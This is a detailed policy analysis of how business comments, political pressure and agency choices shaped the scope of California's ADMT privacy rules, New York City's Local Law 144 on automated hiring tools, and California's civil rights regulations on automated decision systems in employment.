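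Labor groups asked for a broader definition, a stronger right to opt out and a role for workers and unions in risk assessments. Organizers of app-based drivers sent the agency accounts of what they called "robo-firings". One driver said he lost more than a month of work when Uber deactivated his account after someone tried to open a fake one with his details. The final rules apply if software alone terminates a driver's contract, but not if an employee properly reviews the case first, even if the software's warning was the main reason for the decision.

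In EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment, Cybersecurity* (2025), consumer, labor and other groups complained that the agency had adopted none of their January recommendations and that each version conceded more to business. The successive drafts of the ADMT definition support this complaint, but it is less accurate for the rulemaking as a whole. The CPPA says that its list of sensitive locations, where some profiling still requires a risk assessment, incorporates commenters' feedback about places that can reveal private information. Visits to a food pantry, for example, can reveal that someone is poor. But the list replaced a broader trigger that had covered all publicly accessible places, so privacy advocates mainly influenced which places remained covered.

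### The agency's explanation

The agency says it narrowed the definition of ADMT because commenters recommended closer alignment with other jurisdictions, and because a narrower definition would simplify implementation. This is direct evidence that comments influenced the decision, but it explains some cuts better than others.

Alignment with other states is a reasonable explanation for the human-involvement test but a poor one for removing insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions, which moved California away from those states. The agency describes the shorter list as consistent with the Colorado Privacy Act, but that law covers all three. CCIA asked California to follow other states more closely, and its comment named insurance and criminal justice among the fields those states cover.

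The agency says its revised wording on exempt tools harmonizes with the California Civil Rights Council's regulations on automated systems in employment. It borrowed the council's approach to exemptions but not its broader definition of automated systems, which includes those that facilitate human decisions.

The remaining reason is simplification, which the agency gives repeatedly, usually with the words "at this time". It never concedes that the broader rules were unlawful. When a supporter of the revision said that the old definition of AI had over-expanded the rules, the agency disagreed and said it was "exercising its discretion" in removing the term. A future board could therefore restore the "key factor" test without contradicting the agency's earlier statements about what the statute allows.

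### What it refused after May

Businesses kept asking for narrower rules in the second comment period. Besides the request to cover only fully automated systems, the agency refused requests to:

- cover only systems that use machine learning to make final decisions
- require reviewers to examine "necessary" information instead of "relevant" information
- let a business rely on a qualified reviewer who analyzes outputs "when appropriate", without reviewing each result
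- exempt "search term software", which recruiters use to filter applicants
- reconsider including ADMT in the rulemaking at all

The third request would have changed the rules the most. It would have let a business reject a thousand applicants automatically and still claim human involvement because a trained employee was available to check the results. The exemption for search software could have had a similar effect at the first stage of hiring. The agency replied that the term was unclear and that the rules should apply if a search decides the outcome without human involvement.

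Some businesses feared that the rule's reference to "relevant" information meant a reviewer would have to read everything in a file. The agency kept the wording but told them that the rule does not require analysis of "all" information. This reading gives businesses some of the flexibility they wanted.

The Business Software Alliance also asked the agency to stop treating the allocation of employees' work as a significant decision. It thought that software that assigns incoming calls at a call center, for example, should not face the same requirements as software that rejects job applicants. The agency refused, and work allocation remains in scope.

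These refusals show that the agency did not accept everything businesses proposed, but they are weaker evidence of independence than they seem. A substantive change would have required another comment period, and the agency had to finish by November 2025. By June, it had reason to resist changes from either side.

### The governor, the legislators and the cost estimate

On April 23, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board and urged it to scale back the ADMT rules. He warned of "significant unintended consequences" and "substantial costs", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) later quoted his advice to issue the regulations voters had called for "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate".

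Newsom's influence probably began well before his letter, which he sent after the board had told staff on April 4 to narrow the rules. He wrote that his office had been raising these concerns with agency staff "over the last year", in conversations that do not appear in the public comments. The governor also has some power over the board, since he appoints two of its five members, including the chair, and members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them.

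Eighteen members of the California Legislature, in *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), had already told the agency on February 19 that it had no authority to regulate AI and that the ADMT rules "need to be scaled back". They noted that the legislature had considered many AI bills in 2024 and would continue that work, and they told the board to work with elected officials instead of acting alone. They also objected to board member Drew Liebert's suggestion that the legislature couldn't deal with AI adequately.

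CalChamber wrote that letter. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025) reports that the lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed this to reporters, while CalChamber declined to say whether it had played a role. The legislators' arguments are therefore not independent confirmation of the business case. Their signatures still added pressure, because legislators, unlike a trade association, can change an agency's powers and budget. A count of business comments would leave the letter out because it arrived on official letterhead.

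In an open letter of April 15, more than three weeks before the revised text came out, EPIC (2025) and other signatories expressed "deep concern" about pressure on the agency to abandon or greatly reduce the rules.

Cost was central to the legislators' case. They cited an estimate of $3.5 billion in the first year, $1 billion a year for the next ten years and 98,000 initial job losses. These figures covered the whole package of rules, and the first-year figure matches the agency's own estimate. CalChamber argued that the agency had drastically underestimated the costs. Critics could therefore use the estimate both as an official admission that the rules were expensive and as a minimum for their actual cost.

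A high headline cost estimate also gave the board a reason to change the definition in particular. Businesses outside the scope of the ADMT rules pay nothing to comply with them, so narrowing the scope reduces the estimate more than simplifying individual duties does. The 83% fall in the estimated cost of the ADMT rules fits this explanation, as does the Business Software Alliance's account of the May 1 meeting, which said that reducing the economic impact was "a clear priority" for several board members.

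The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025) cited the lower direct cost of $1.2 billion in June but argued that the rules would still harm growth and burden small businesses.

Business groups also warned of lawsuits. Daily Journal's *Tech industry clashes with California Privacy Agency over AI, data rules* (2025) describes "a procession" of organizations at the February hearing that threatened legal action or predicted economic harm. The European argument may have mattered most here. Even if the agency expected to win in court, it could have preferred a definition that gave businesses less reason to sue.

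### A divided board

Akin Gump's *CPPA Opens Public Comment Period for Proposed AI Regulations* reports that a divided board voted to advance the rules on November 8, 2024, before the formal comment period began. Board member Alastair Mactaggart, who had helped write the 2020 ballot measure, said at that meeting that the draft would require risk assessments from "almost any business using software", and that businesses should not have to offer an opt-out if a human is materially involved in a decision. Another member, Jeffrey Worthe, called the limits on advertising to a company's own customers a "pretty strange restriction".

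The two men made those remarks two weeks before the agency published its formal proposal, and two of the largest cuts in the May revision later matched them. CalChamber quoted both men in its February letter to support its own requests. When the final rule agrees with a business comment on advertising or human involvement, the idea for both may have come from a board member.

Businesses may still have influenced the views the board expressed at the meeting. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Faces Lobbying in Writing AI Rules* (2023) reported that technology companies and privacy advocates were already lobbying the agency and disagreed over how broad the rules should be. Those earlier comments may also have contributed to the first narrowing, from "facilitate" to "substantially facilitate". The National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* reported that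 the new version addressed some of the concerns raised by the first draft.

### How much to credit to comment alone

The timing of the second narrowing is the best evidence that formal comments were not enough to move the agency. Staff had all the comments by February 19, but the text they brought to the board on April 4 barely changed the ADMT article. The large cuts came only after the board's instructions. If the volume or quality of the comments had been enough, more of the change would probably have appeared in the April text. However, staff may have deliberately left such important policy questions to the board, and board members may themselves have found the comments persuasive.

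Similar wording is weaker evidence of influence than it first seems. CalChamber asked for a rule limited to decisions "without human involvement", and those exact words are now in the definition. But the British data protection regulator uses almost the same phrase in its guidance on automated decisions, so the agency could have found it without CalChamber. The deletions proposed in the European-law letter are a more distinctive match, because the commenter identified two verbs and an example and the agency removed all three. Some of those deletions would have followed from the new definition anyway, because "substantially facilitating" does not fit a test based on human involvement.

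The agency confirmed in its replies that it narrowed the definition partly in response to comments, but it also referred to other pressure. In response to the claim that it could regulate only fully automated systems, it said that its rules "align with efforts by Governor Newsom and the Legislature". It would have had little reason to mention that alignment if it cared only about the merits of the comments.

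After the board adopted the rules, CalChamber (2025) said that board members had "seemingly ignored" hundreds of pages of comments, as well as requests from the governor and legislators. That is hard to accept, because the agency had granted most of the main ADMT requests in CalChamber's own February letter. CalChamber had reasons to sound disappointed, including the chance that the legislature or a court might change the rules further. It had also lost on some important points, such as notices before use and a separate opt-out right.

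The smaller changes came mostly from comments, most clearly the limit on the profiling clause. The new definitions of housing, financial services and healthcare services probably did too, since the agency says they respond to requests for clarity and they involved little political conflict.

Industry comment was probably one of several causes of the revised definition of ADMT and the removal of behavioral advertising. The staff's April text suggests that the agency might have made only modest changes to the ADMT rules if the governor and legislators had said nothing. If businesses had filed no comments, the board would still have faced Mactaggart's objections, the governor's warnings and a $3.5 billion estimate. But it would have lacked a detailed legal argument and a list of provisions to remove, and might have chosen a milder fix, such as clarifying "substantially facilitate".

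## New York City's rules on hiring tools

New York City narrowed the scope of its hiring rules most before the formal comment period began. The city council's law covers software that "substantially" assists a hiring decision. The first draft of the rules, from September 2022, limited coverage to software whose output outweighs or overrides everything else. By April 2023, the agency writing the rules had narrowed that definition slightly further and widened another.

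### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) in November 2021, and it became law without the mayor's signature. *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* (2022), by the law firm Proskauer, gives the statutory definition of an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). The software must use artificial intelligence, machine learning, data analytics or statistical modeling to produce a simplified output, such as a score, and that output must "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making.

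An employer must have an automated employment decision tool audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

The audit compares the software's results for applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the software selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group to get an "impact ratio". In one official example, a résumé screener advances 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84. If the software produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

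Federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In another official example, white applicants have a ratio of 0.58 when software scores applicants for "culture fit." Other discrimination laws might apply, but Local Law 144 would let the employer keep using the software as long as it published the figure.

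### Two definitions in three versions

The council assigned the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) to write and enforce the rules. The department published its first draft on September 23, 2022, in a *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*. It issued a second notice with the same title on December 23 and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* in April 2023.

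| Version | An output "substantially assists or replaces" a decision if the employer… | "Machine learning" and the related terms cover techniques that… |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to "overrule or modify" other conclusions | predict or classify, let a computer help choose the inputs, their weights and other parameters, and refine these through cross-validation or training and testing data |
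| December 2022 | does any of the same things, except that "modify" no longer counts | meet the same conditions |
| April 2023 | meets the December test | predict or classify and let a computer help choose the inputs, their weights and, "if applicable", other parameters |

The "more weight" test can produce odd results. Suppose a software score counts for 24% of a hiring decision and four other criteria count for 19% each. The score has the greatest weight, so the employer needs an audit. If the score counts for 49% and an interview for 51%, the employer doesn't need one, although the software has about twice as much influence as in the first case.

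Deleting "or modify" removed cases in which software changes a recruiter's assessment without determining the decision. For example, a recruiter might rate an applicant 8 out of 10, see a poor software score and lower the rating to 6. The September draft would have covered that use. The later versions cover it only if the score also counts for more than any other criterion. DCWP said it had changed the definition "to ensure it is focused".

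The final rule also clarified, in applicants' favor, that an employer that uses an AEDT to screen résumés needs an audit even if people make the final hiring decision. As in California, carefully interviewing the applicants who pass the screen doesn't exempt the employer from the law.

The September draft already contained all the main limits, and lawyers for employers noticed them immediately. Proskauer wrote that the draft's definitions "narrow some of the more broadly worded language in the Law", and Littler (2022), another employer-side firm, told clients the draft would "define and limit the scope" of the statutory test. Formal comments therefore can't have caused the main narrowing, though they may have helped preserve it.

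### Who influenced the first draft?

Before September, DCWP had received five online comments on a separate rulemaking, *Force-fed Products, Open Captioning in Motion Picture Theaters* (2022), which set the penalties for violating Local Law 144. The commenters included Shea Brown, who runs the algorithm-auditing firm BABL AI, and Merve Hickok of AIethicist.org. Brown's firm later opposed the narrow definition, so these comments aren't evidence that employers asked for it.

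In a January 2023 letter to Mayor Eric Adams, a coalition of local civil rights and community groups called AHEAD alleged more directly that business interests had encouraged regulators to draft "an extremely narrow definition" (DCWP, *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, 2023). But AHEAD didn't name any company or describe any meeting. It said the lobbying had taken place over "the past several months", which could refer to the period before the first draft or to the public comments that followed.

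Academic research supports the allegation only in part. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) analyzed public comments on the rules and found that industry lobbying shaped the definition of an AEDT. Those comments could help explain why DCWP dropped "or modify", but they came too late to explain the September limits.

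City procedure also favored a narrow rule. Before DCWP could publish the draft, the city's Law Department had to certify that it was, as far as practicable, "narrowly drawn to achieve its stated purpose". The mayor's Office of Operations certified that the draft minimized compliance costs. These requirements could have encouraged caution even if no employer had contacted the department. But they don't explain why DCWP chose a test based on the greatest weight. Both certificates also refer to the rule's purpose, and the council had written "assist" as well as "replace" into the law.

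Business influence on the first draft is therefore plausible but unproven.

### What employers and vendors asked for

ADP, a large payroll and human-resources software company, welcomed the September definition, saying it would keep the law from interfering with "supplemental uses" of machine learning in hiring. In its letter, ADP described the test as covering software that would "overrule or modify" a human decision and did not object to either verb. DCWP later deleted "or modify", citing issues raised in comments, but did not say whose comments.

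The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked DCWP to narrow the rule by deleting the tests that cover software whose output is given the most weight or is used to overrule other conclusions. The rule would then have covered only software that an employer relies on with no other factors considered. DCWP refused this request, along with the Chamber's request to exempt software that searches résumés for skills or experience.

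NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, asked for a healthcare exemption in a comment on DCWP's web page for the first draft, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one year and said that waiting 10 business days after giving notice would prolong staff shortages. The final rule has no such exemption, but employers can give the notice on the employment section of their website, which may reduce the delay.

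Businesses also lost an argument over who could audit hiring tools. The September draft could have allowed a vendor's own employees to audit its software if they had not helped develop or use it. In December, DCWP barred auditors who work for, or have a financial interest in, the vendor or the employer. ADP and the Chamber asked DCWP to restore the September version, but it refused.

Industry commenters had more success on timing. The National Law Review reports that the city delayed enforcement from January 1, 2023 to April 15 and then to July 5, after an unusually high volume of comments. The final date gave employers about three months after the rules were adopted, whereas ADP had wanted at least 180 days and the Chamber had wanted a year from April 15.

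### What critics of the narrow definition asked for

Data & Society, a research institute, argued in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the draft misunderstood how employers use these tools. In most commercial systems, it wrote, software sorts and scores applicants and people make the final decision. It suspected that most scored applicants would have no protection. DCWP's later example about early screening partly answers this concern, since the rules cover rejections made by software alone, even at the first stage. But the example doesn't help an applicant whose low score is one of several things a recruiter considers.

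BABL AI made the same objection from experience with the products, saying that companies very rarely deploy software as the only factor, the primary factor or a way to overrule people. An interview tool, for example, might display a personality score beside the applicant's profile and test results, and the employer could then say that the score was only one consideration. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, added that very few organizations measure how much weight they give a tool's output. Both companies had a commercial interest in a broad law that would require more audits, but regardless of that interest, a rule based on relative weight is hard to apply if nobody records the weights.

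DCWP adopted none of the changes that critics proposed. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, wanted DCWP to drop the requirement that the output have the greatest weight and to restore "or modify". The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, would have accepted the ordinary meaning of "substantially assist" or a test that included any "important or significant factor".

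CDT also objected to a December change in the definition of screening. The September draft had defined it as deciding whether "someone" should advance in the hiring process. The revision replaced "someone" with an employee being considered for promotion or a candidate for employment, meaning a person who has already applied for a specific job. CDT warned that this more clearly excluded software used to decide who sees a job advertisement or hears from a recruiter.

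### The definition that DCWP widened

Cross-validation checks whether a model works on data not used to fit it. A developer holds back part of the data, fits the model to the rest and tests its predictions on the part held back, then repeats the process with different parts. The first two drafts covered a technique only if its developers refined it this way or by "using training and testing data". A vendor that fitted a formula to all its past hiring records and set none aside for testing could have argued that its product was outside the law, so the clause could have encouraged less careful testing.

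Commenters disagreed about how to change the definition. BABL AI wanted to delete all of it because simple algorithms can also discriminate, and Data & Society wanted the rule to cover any algorithmic scoring. Mike Fetzer, who filed several comments, wanted a narrower rule. On DCWP's page for the second draft, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), he recommended adopting Congress's definitions of artificial intelligence and machine learning and removing "statistical modelling" and "data analytics". If DCWP kept its own definition, he wanted it to explain cross-validation.

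DCWP instead deleted the clause and said it had changed the definition "to expand its scope" in response to issues raised in comments. The timing, the content of the critics' requests and the agency's explanation suggest that public comments helped widen the rule. But the critics did not get everything they wanted, because a computer must still help choose the inputs and their weights. The definition therefore probably excludes a formula that a manager writes by hand, such as 10 points for a degree and 5 for each year of experience.

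The change may also have had little practical effect, because a tool must meet both definitions to be covered. A simple statistical model that the new wording includes still needs no audit if its score counts for less than the interview.

Critics had more influence on the content of audits than on which employers must get one. Besides the stricter independence rule, DCWP required employers to publish the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and results for combinations of race and sex. BABL AI and CDT had asked in January for the applicant numbers, which help readers judge whether a ratio is reliable.

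### How few employers posted audits

The law took effect on July 5, 2023. That autumn, for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the required documents as job seekers would. They searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers about any documents the students had not found.

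Researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) had posted a notice.

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer might use no AEDT, might have decided that its software was out of scope, or might have emailed its notice to applicants, which the students could not have seen because they never applied for jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

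Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, but by early November 2024 they had collected only 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not meet the definition of an AEDT, so the gap between the two percentages may overstate violations.

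The audits that employers did publish were mostly favorable. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors told Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, that many automated employment decision tools on the market fail that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

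Those clients had a reason to keep quiet, because a poor ratio could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. Such a case can cost far more than the city's fines, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews.

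*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services company, reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17. It also says the department had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to 311, the city's information line, operators routed only three correctly.

The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Some people who tried to complain may not have reached the right office, and others did not know that software had scored them. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits.

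### Narrow scope, employer discretion and weak enforcement

Weak enforcement, apart from the law's definitions, caused some of the law's failure. If the state auditors were right about the 17 problems, DCWP could have found them under the existing definitions. Some employers also had audits of in-scope software but did not publish them, which shows that they ignored a duty they knew they had.

The evidence on the law's narrow scope is less direct. When Wright and colleagues contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. That fits the critics' prediction that most users would fall outside the law, but some of the 23 may not have used hiring software. One employer reported using AEDTs elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, so the law changed its behavior but did not lead to an audit.

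An employer's duties under Local Law 144 can depend on whether its internal process gives a tool's score the greatest weight, so two companies using identical software can have different duties. Applicants can't see the difference, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt. According to Wright and colleagues, the law also gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively or demand records. The department can check public websites, but those don't show how a recruiter used a score.

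CDT's "important or significant factor" test would have covered more software but still left employers to judge how much the software mattered in hiring. Data & Society's proposal to cover any algorithmic scoring would have removed most of that discretion, because a regulator would have had to show only that the software scored applicants. It would also have required audits for scores that recruiters barely used.

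Nobody knows how many employers use software that meets the definition, so it is impossible to say how many of the missing audits result from each cause. Better enforcement would probably uncover more violations, but it could not require audits from employers that the definition properly excludes.

The response in 2026 has focused on enforcement. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper warned employers in January that the department might take a stricter approach. In August 2026, the department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directed employers to the 2021 law and its existing rule.

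## California's civil rights rules on employment: a broad definition that survived

On March 21, 2025, two weeks before the privacy agency's board told its staff to narrow the definition of ADMT, the California Civil Rights Council adopted a broad definition of its own. The Council writes the regulations under the state's employment discrimination law, and its definition covers software that "facilitates" a person's decision. It omits the word "substantially", and careful human review doesn't take a system out of scope. Business groups objected to the definition during 2024 and won only a small change to it. They had much more success with the duties and liabilities that came with it, especially for companies that sell hiring software.

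### Rules built on an existing ban

California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) prohibits employers from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability. It also prohibits neutral-looking practices that have an "adverse impact" on a protected group, unless the employer can justify them. The Council's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the rules gives examples from hiring software. A color-blind applicant may be unable to play a game that involves clicking dots of various colors. Software that ranks applicants by the hours they can work may disadvantage people with certain religious commitments or medical conditions.

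The Council held a hearing on algorithms and bias in April 2021. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, date its first draft of the rules to March 15, 2022. The formal notice followed on May 17, 2024. The Council revised the proposal in October 2024 and again in February 2025. It attributed the changes to public comments but didn't say whose in its *Notice of First Modification to Text of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2024) and *Notice of Second Modification* (2025). The agenda for its March meeting (California Civil Rights Council, 2025) lists a "final unmodified text", so the February changes were probably the last of any substance. The rules took effect on October 1, 2025.

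### "Facilitates" stays in

The May 2024 proposal covered any process that screens, evaluates, categorizes, recommends or "otherwise makes a decision or facilitates human ..." affecting applicants or employees. The final definition, as Fisher Phillips' *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules for Automated Decision Systems* quotes it, covers a process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making regarding an employment benefit".

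The revised definition drops the list of verbs, but this probably matters little, since software that screens or recommends applicants normally facilitates a decision about them. The new ending modestly narrows the definition. Under the Council's existing regulations, an employer can be liable when discrimination deprives someone of an "employment benefit", so the revised definition covers decisions about the same things the law already protects. Software that adjusts the office heating, for example, affects employees but now clearly falls outside the definition.

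The proposal excluded word processors, spreadsheets and map navigation. The Council took this idea from a 2020 federal executive order that exempted AI embedded in common commercial products. The final rules exempt more kinds of ordinary software, as long as it doesn't itself make a decision about an employment benefit. The rules therefore cover a screening product that scores applicants for a recruiter, but not a spreadsheet that a manager uses to sort them.

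The definition grew in one respect. Waddell and colleagues, lawyers at the employer-side firm Littler, note that it now includes systems that generate "content", which brings in generative AI. They also think a fixed questionnaire could count as an automated-decision system merely because applicants fill it in on a computer. Data Protection Report's *California’s anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) warned employers that they might be covered even if they were "quite confident" that they did not use AI to recruit or assess people.

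### What the Council conceded

Most of the concessions were in other parts of the rules.

| Provision | May 2024 proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors as "agents" | Anyone who provides services related to employment decisions, including payroll, or who administers the software for an employer | Those who perform a function that employers traditionally perform, such as screening applicants |
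| Aiding and abetting | Expressly applies to the software's designers, developers, advertisers and vendors | No longer extends to them expressly |
| Who keeps records | Employers, and anyone who sells or provides the software | Employers and other covered entities, but not mere sellers |
| Which data they keep | All data used to develop or apply the system, including training data | Inputs, outputs and data used to develop or customize the system for a particular employer |
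| Bias testing | Evidence of testing is relevant to an employer's defense | Evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a claim or a defense |
| Adverse impact | A practice that limits, screens out, ranks or prioritizes people on a protected basis | Requires a "substantial disparity" |

The definition of "agent" matters because FEHA treats an employer's agent as an employer. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a job applicant can directly sue a business agent that has at least five employees and carries out FEHA-regulated activities on the employer's behalf. The Council wanted to include software vendors because employers often don't know how a product works or what biases it has. It cited a case from Houston in which a vendor scored teachers' performance with an algorithm that it treated as a trade secret, so the school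 district couldn't check the scores.

The final wording still covers a vendor that screens applicants for an employer, but probably not one that only runs its payroll. According to Orrick's *California's New AI Employment Rules* (2025), the wording largely follows *Raines* and likely does not significantly extend the law to companies it didn't already regulate. Some vendors must also still meet the record-keeping duty, because an agent counts as an employer.

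The change's effect on liability for aiding and abetting is less certain. Waddell and colleagues write that the rules "no longer" create this liability for companies such as developers and advertisers. But the Council had presented the deleted clause as clarifying a general ban on aiding and abetting already in its regulations, so removing it might leave the question to the courts. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) reported that the Council left the Legislature to decide how much liability AI developers should face.

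Employers gained from several smaller edits:

- The proposal treated questions about optimism, emotional stability or extroversion as possible medical examinations. The final rules restrict such questions only if they are likely to elicit information about a disability.
- A "proxy", meaning a neutral trait that can stand in for a protected one, must now be "closely correlated" with the protected trait. The proposal required only a correlation.
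- An employer defending a practice with an adverse impact would have had to show that no less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. The Council removed this burden from most of the rules but kept it in a section on disability.
- The proposal said that software alone could not provide the individual assessment that an employer must make before rejecting someone over a criminal record. The Council deleted this, which Waddell and colleagues take to mean that fully automated background checks are lawful.

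The last edit removed one of the few provisions in the proposal that would have required human involvement. The Council kept the definition, which still covers systems with human involvement.

### Bias testing as evidence

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that the proposal had no "safe harbor", a guarantee that a company wouldn't be liable if it had taken reasonable steps to reduce risk. The Council didn't add one, but under the final rules a court can consider the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of an employer's testing, along with the results and what the employer did about them.

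Suppose an employer tests its screening software and finds that it rejects older applicants at a much higher rate. The test will help the employer's defense if it fixes the problem, but a rejected applicant can use the test against the employer if it ignores the result. An employer that never tests avoids creating that evidence, but the applicant can then point to the lack of testing.

The rules do not require anti-bias testing, although Waddell and colleagues list it among the requirements. As they explain later in the same article, testing is neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid liability. The rules are still less favorable to employers than the May 2024 proposal in one way, because the proposal mentioned testing only as something that could support a defense.

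### Who wanted a narrower definition

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the definition "overly broad" in its July 2024 comment. It argued that the word "facilitates" would extend the definition to nearly all software outside a short list of exceptions, including many tools that nobody would otherwise call AI. It also objected to the definitions of "agent" and "employment agency", to the record-keeping duties and to the Council's claim of legal authority.

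The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2024), a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 companies, made a more specific proposal in November. It wanted the rules to cover only processes with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether someone gets a job or an employment opportunity. This would have excluded many minor tools, but it might not have excluded a score that a recruiter reads before deciding, since such a score can materially affect who gets the job.

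The Centre also asked the Council to align its rules with those of the privacy agency, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) recommended alignment with similar state and federal rules. Alignment would not necessarily have narrowed the definition, because the privacy agency's draft at that time still covered software that "substantially facilitates" a decision. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a collection of legal definitions of AI, shows that a 2019 bill in Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, covered any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" affecting consumers. Congress never passed the bill, but the Council's wording is almost identical, so the broad definition that businesses disliked had a federal model.

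The Council revised its text twice in response to comments and kept "facilitates" both times. It did replace "impacts applicants or employees", a phrase the Chamber had quoted in its objection, with the reference to employment benefits. The Centre's November letter shows that the new wording was already in the October 2024 draft, so the change could have been a response to the July comments but not to that letter.

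Comments probably also contributed to the concessions on vendors. The Chamber had objected to treating companies as agents merely because their services were "related to" employment decisions, and the Council removed that language. But the Council may have done so because of *Raines*, in which the court tied an agent's liability to activities that FEHA regulates. The proposal arguably went further. The Chamber's letter doesn't mention *Raines*, but it may have drawn the Council's attention to the problem.

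### Why the broad definition cost businesses less

Suppose the software that scores job applicants for the chain of shops in the earlier example gives women lower scores for no good reason, and a store manager reads the scores and the résumés before making each hire. Because of that review, the privacy agency's rules, including their notice and opt-out duties, do not apply to the software, but the Council's rules do. Even if the Council had used the privacy agency's definition, the chain would still have been liable for discrimination.

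Narrowing the definition of an automated-decision system would have made the rules less clear about software without giving employers much protection from lawsuits. According to Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025), an employer may not use "an automated-decision system or selection criteria" that discriminates. A score that a manager uses to choose between applicants is a selection criterion, however the rules define an automated-decision system.

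The definition matters more for record-keeping, because employers must keep data from every covered system for four years. A 2021 statute had already set that period, doubling the minimum from two years, but the Council could choose which data to include and who had to keep it. It gave businesses much of what they wanted on both points. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership had warned that keeping so much personal data would increase privacy and security risks, and the Chamber thought keeping it might be infeasible for systems that constantly change.

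This pattern suggests that businesses had less to gain from a narrower definition here than in the privacy rulemaking, but it doesn't show that they considered the definition harmless. The Chamber expected "unnecessary and ill-fitting compliance burdens", and rejected applicants can sue under FEHA. A company that isn't sure whether the definition covers a tool may also spend money on legal advice or store data unnecessarily.

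### Cost, authority and political attention

The Council said that its proposal would clarify existing law "without imposing any new burdens" and would have no significant economic impact on businesses. This helped the Council, because critics had no official cost estimate to quote comparable to the $3.5 billion figure for the privacy agency's package. The Chamber called for a proper economic analysis and, in the meantime, cited a legislative estimate that a similar bill could cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. However, that estimate was for a different proposal and for public bodies, not businesses.

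The claim of no new burdens was also optimistic. Requiring software sellers to keep training data for four years looks like a new burden, even though the Council described it as correcting a "common misunderstanding" about who had to keep records. The Council's claim that it was only clarifying the law may have made such provisions harder to defend. It dropped or narrowed several provisions that seemed to go beyond existing law, including the duty on sellers and the broad definition of "agent". The word "facilitates" was easier to defend, because an employer was already responsible for a discriminatory decision that a person made with a computer's help.

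The objection that the regulator lacked legal authority was also weaker against the Council than against the privacy agency. CalChamber (2025) told the privacy agency that voters had limited its mission to consumer privacy, which did not include "broader AI regulation". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise accused the Council of expanding FEHA without the Legislature's permission. But the Council has express power to write regulations that implement FEHA, and hiring is central to that law. The privacy agency, by contrast, had to explain why a privacy law should govern decisions about jobs and loans.

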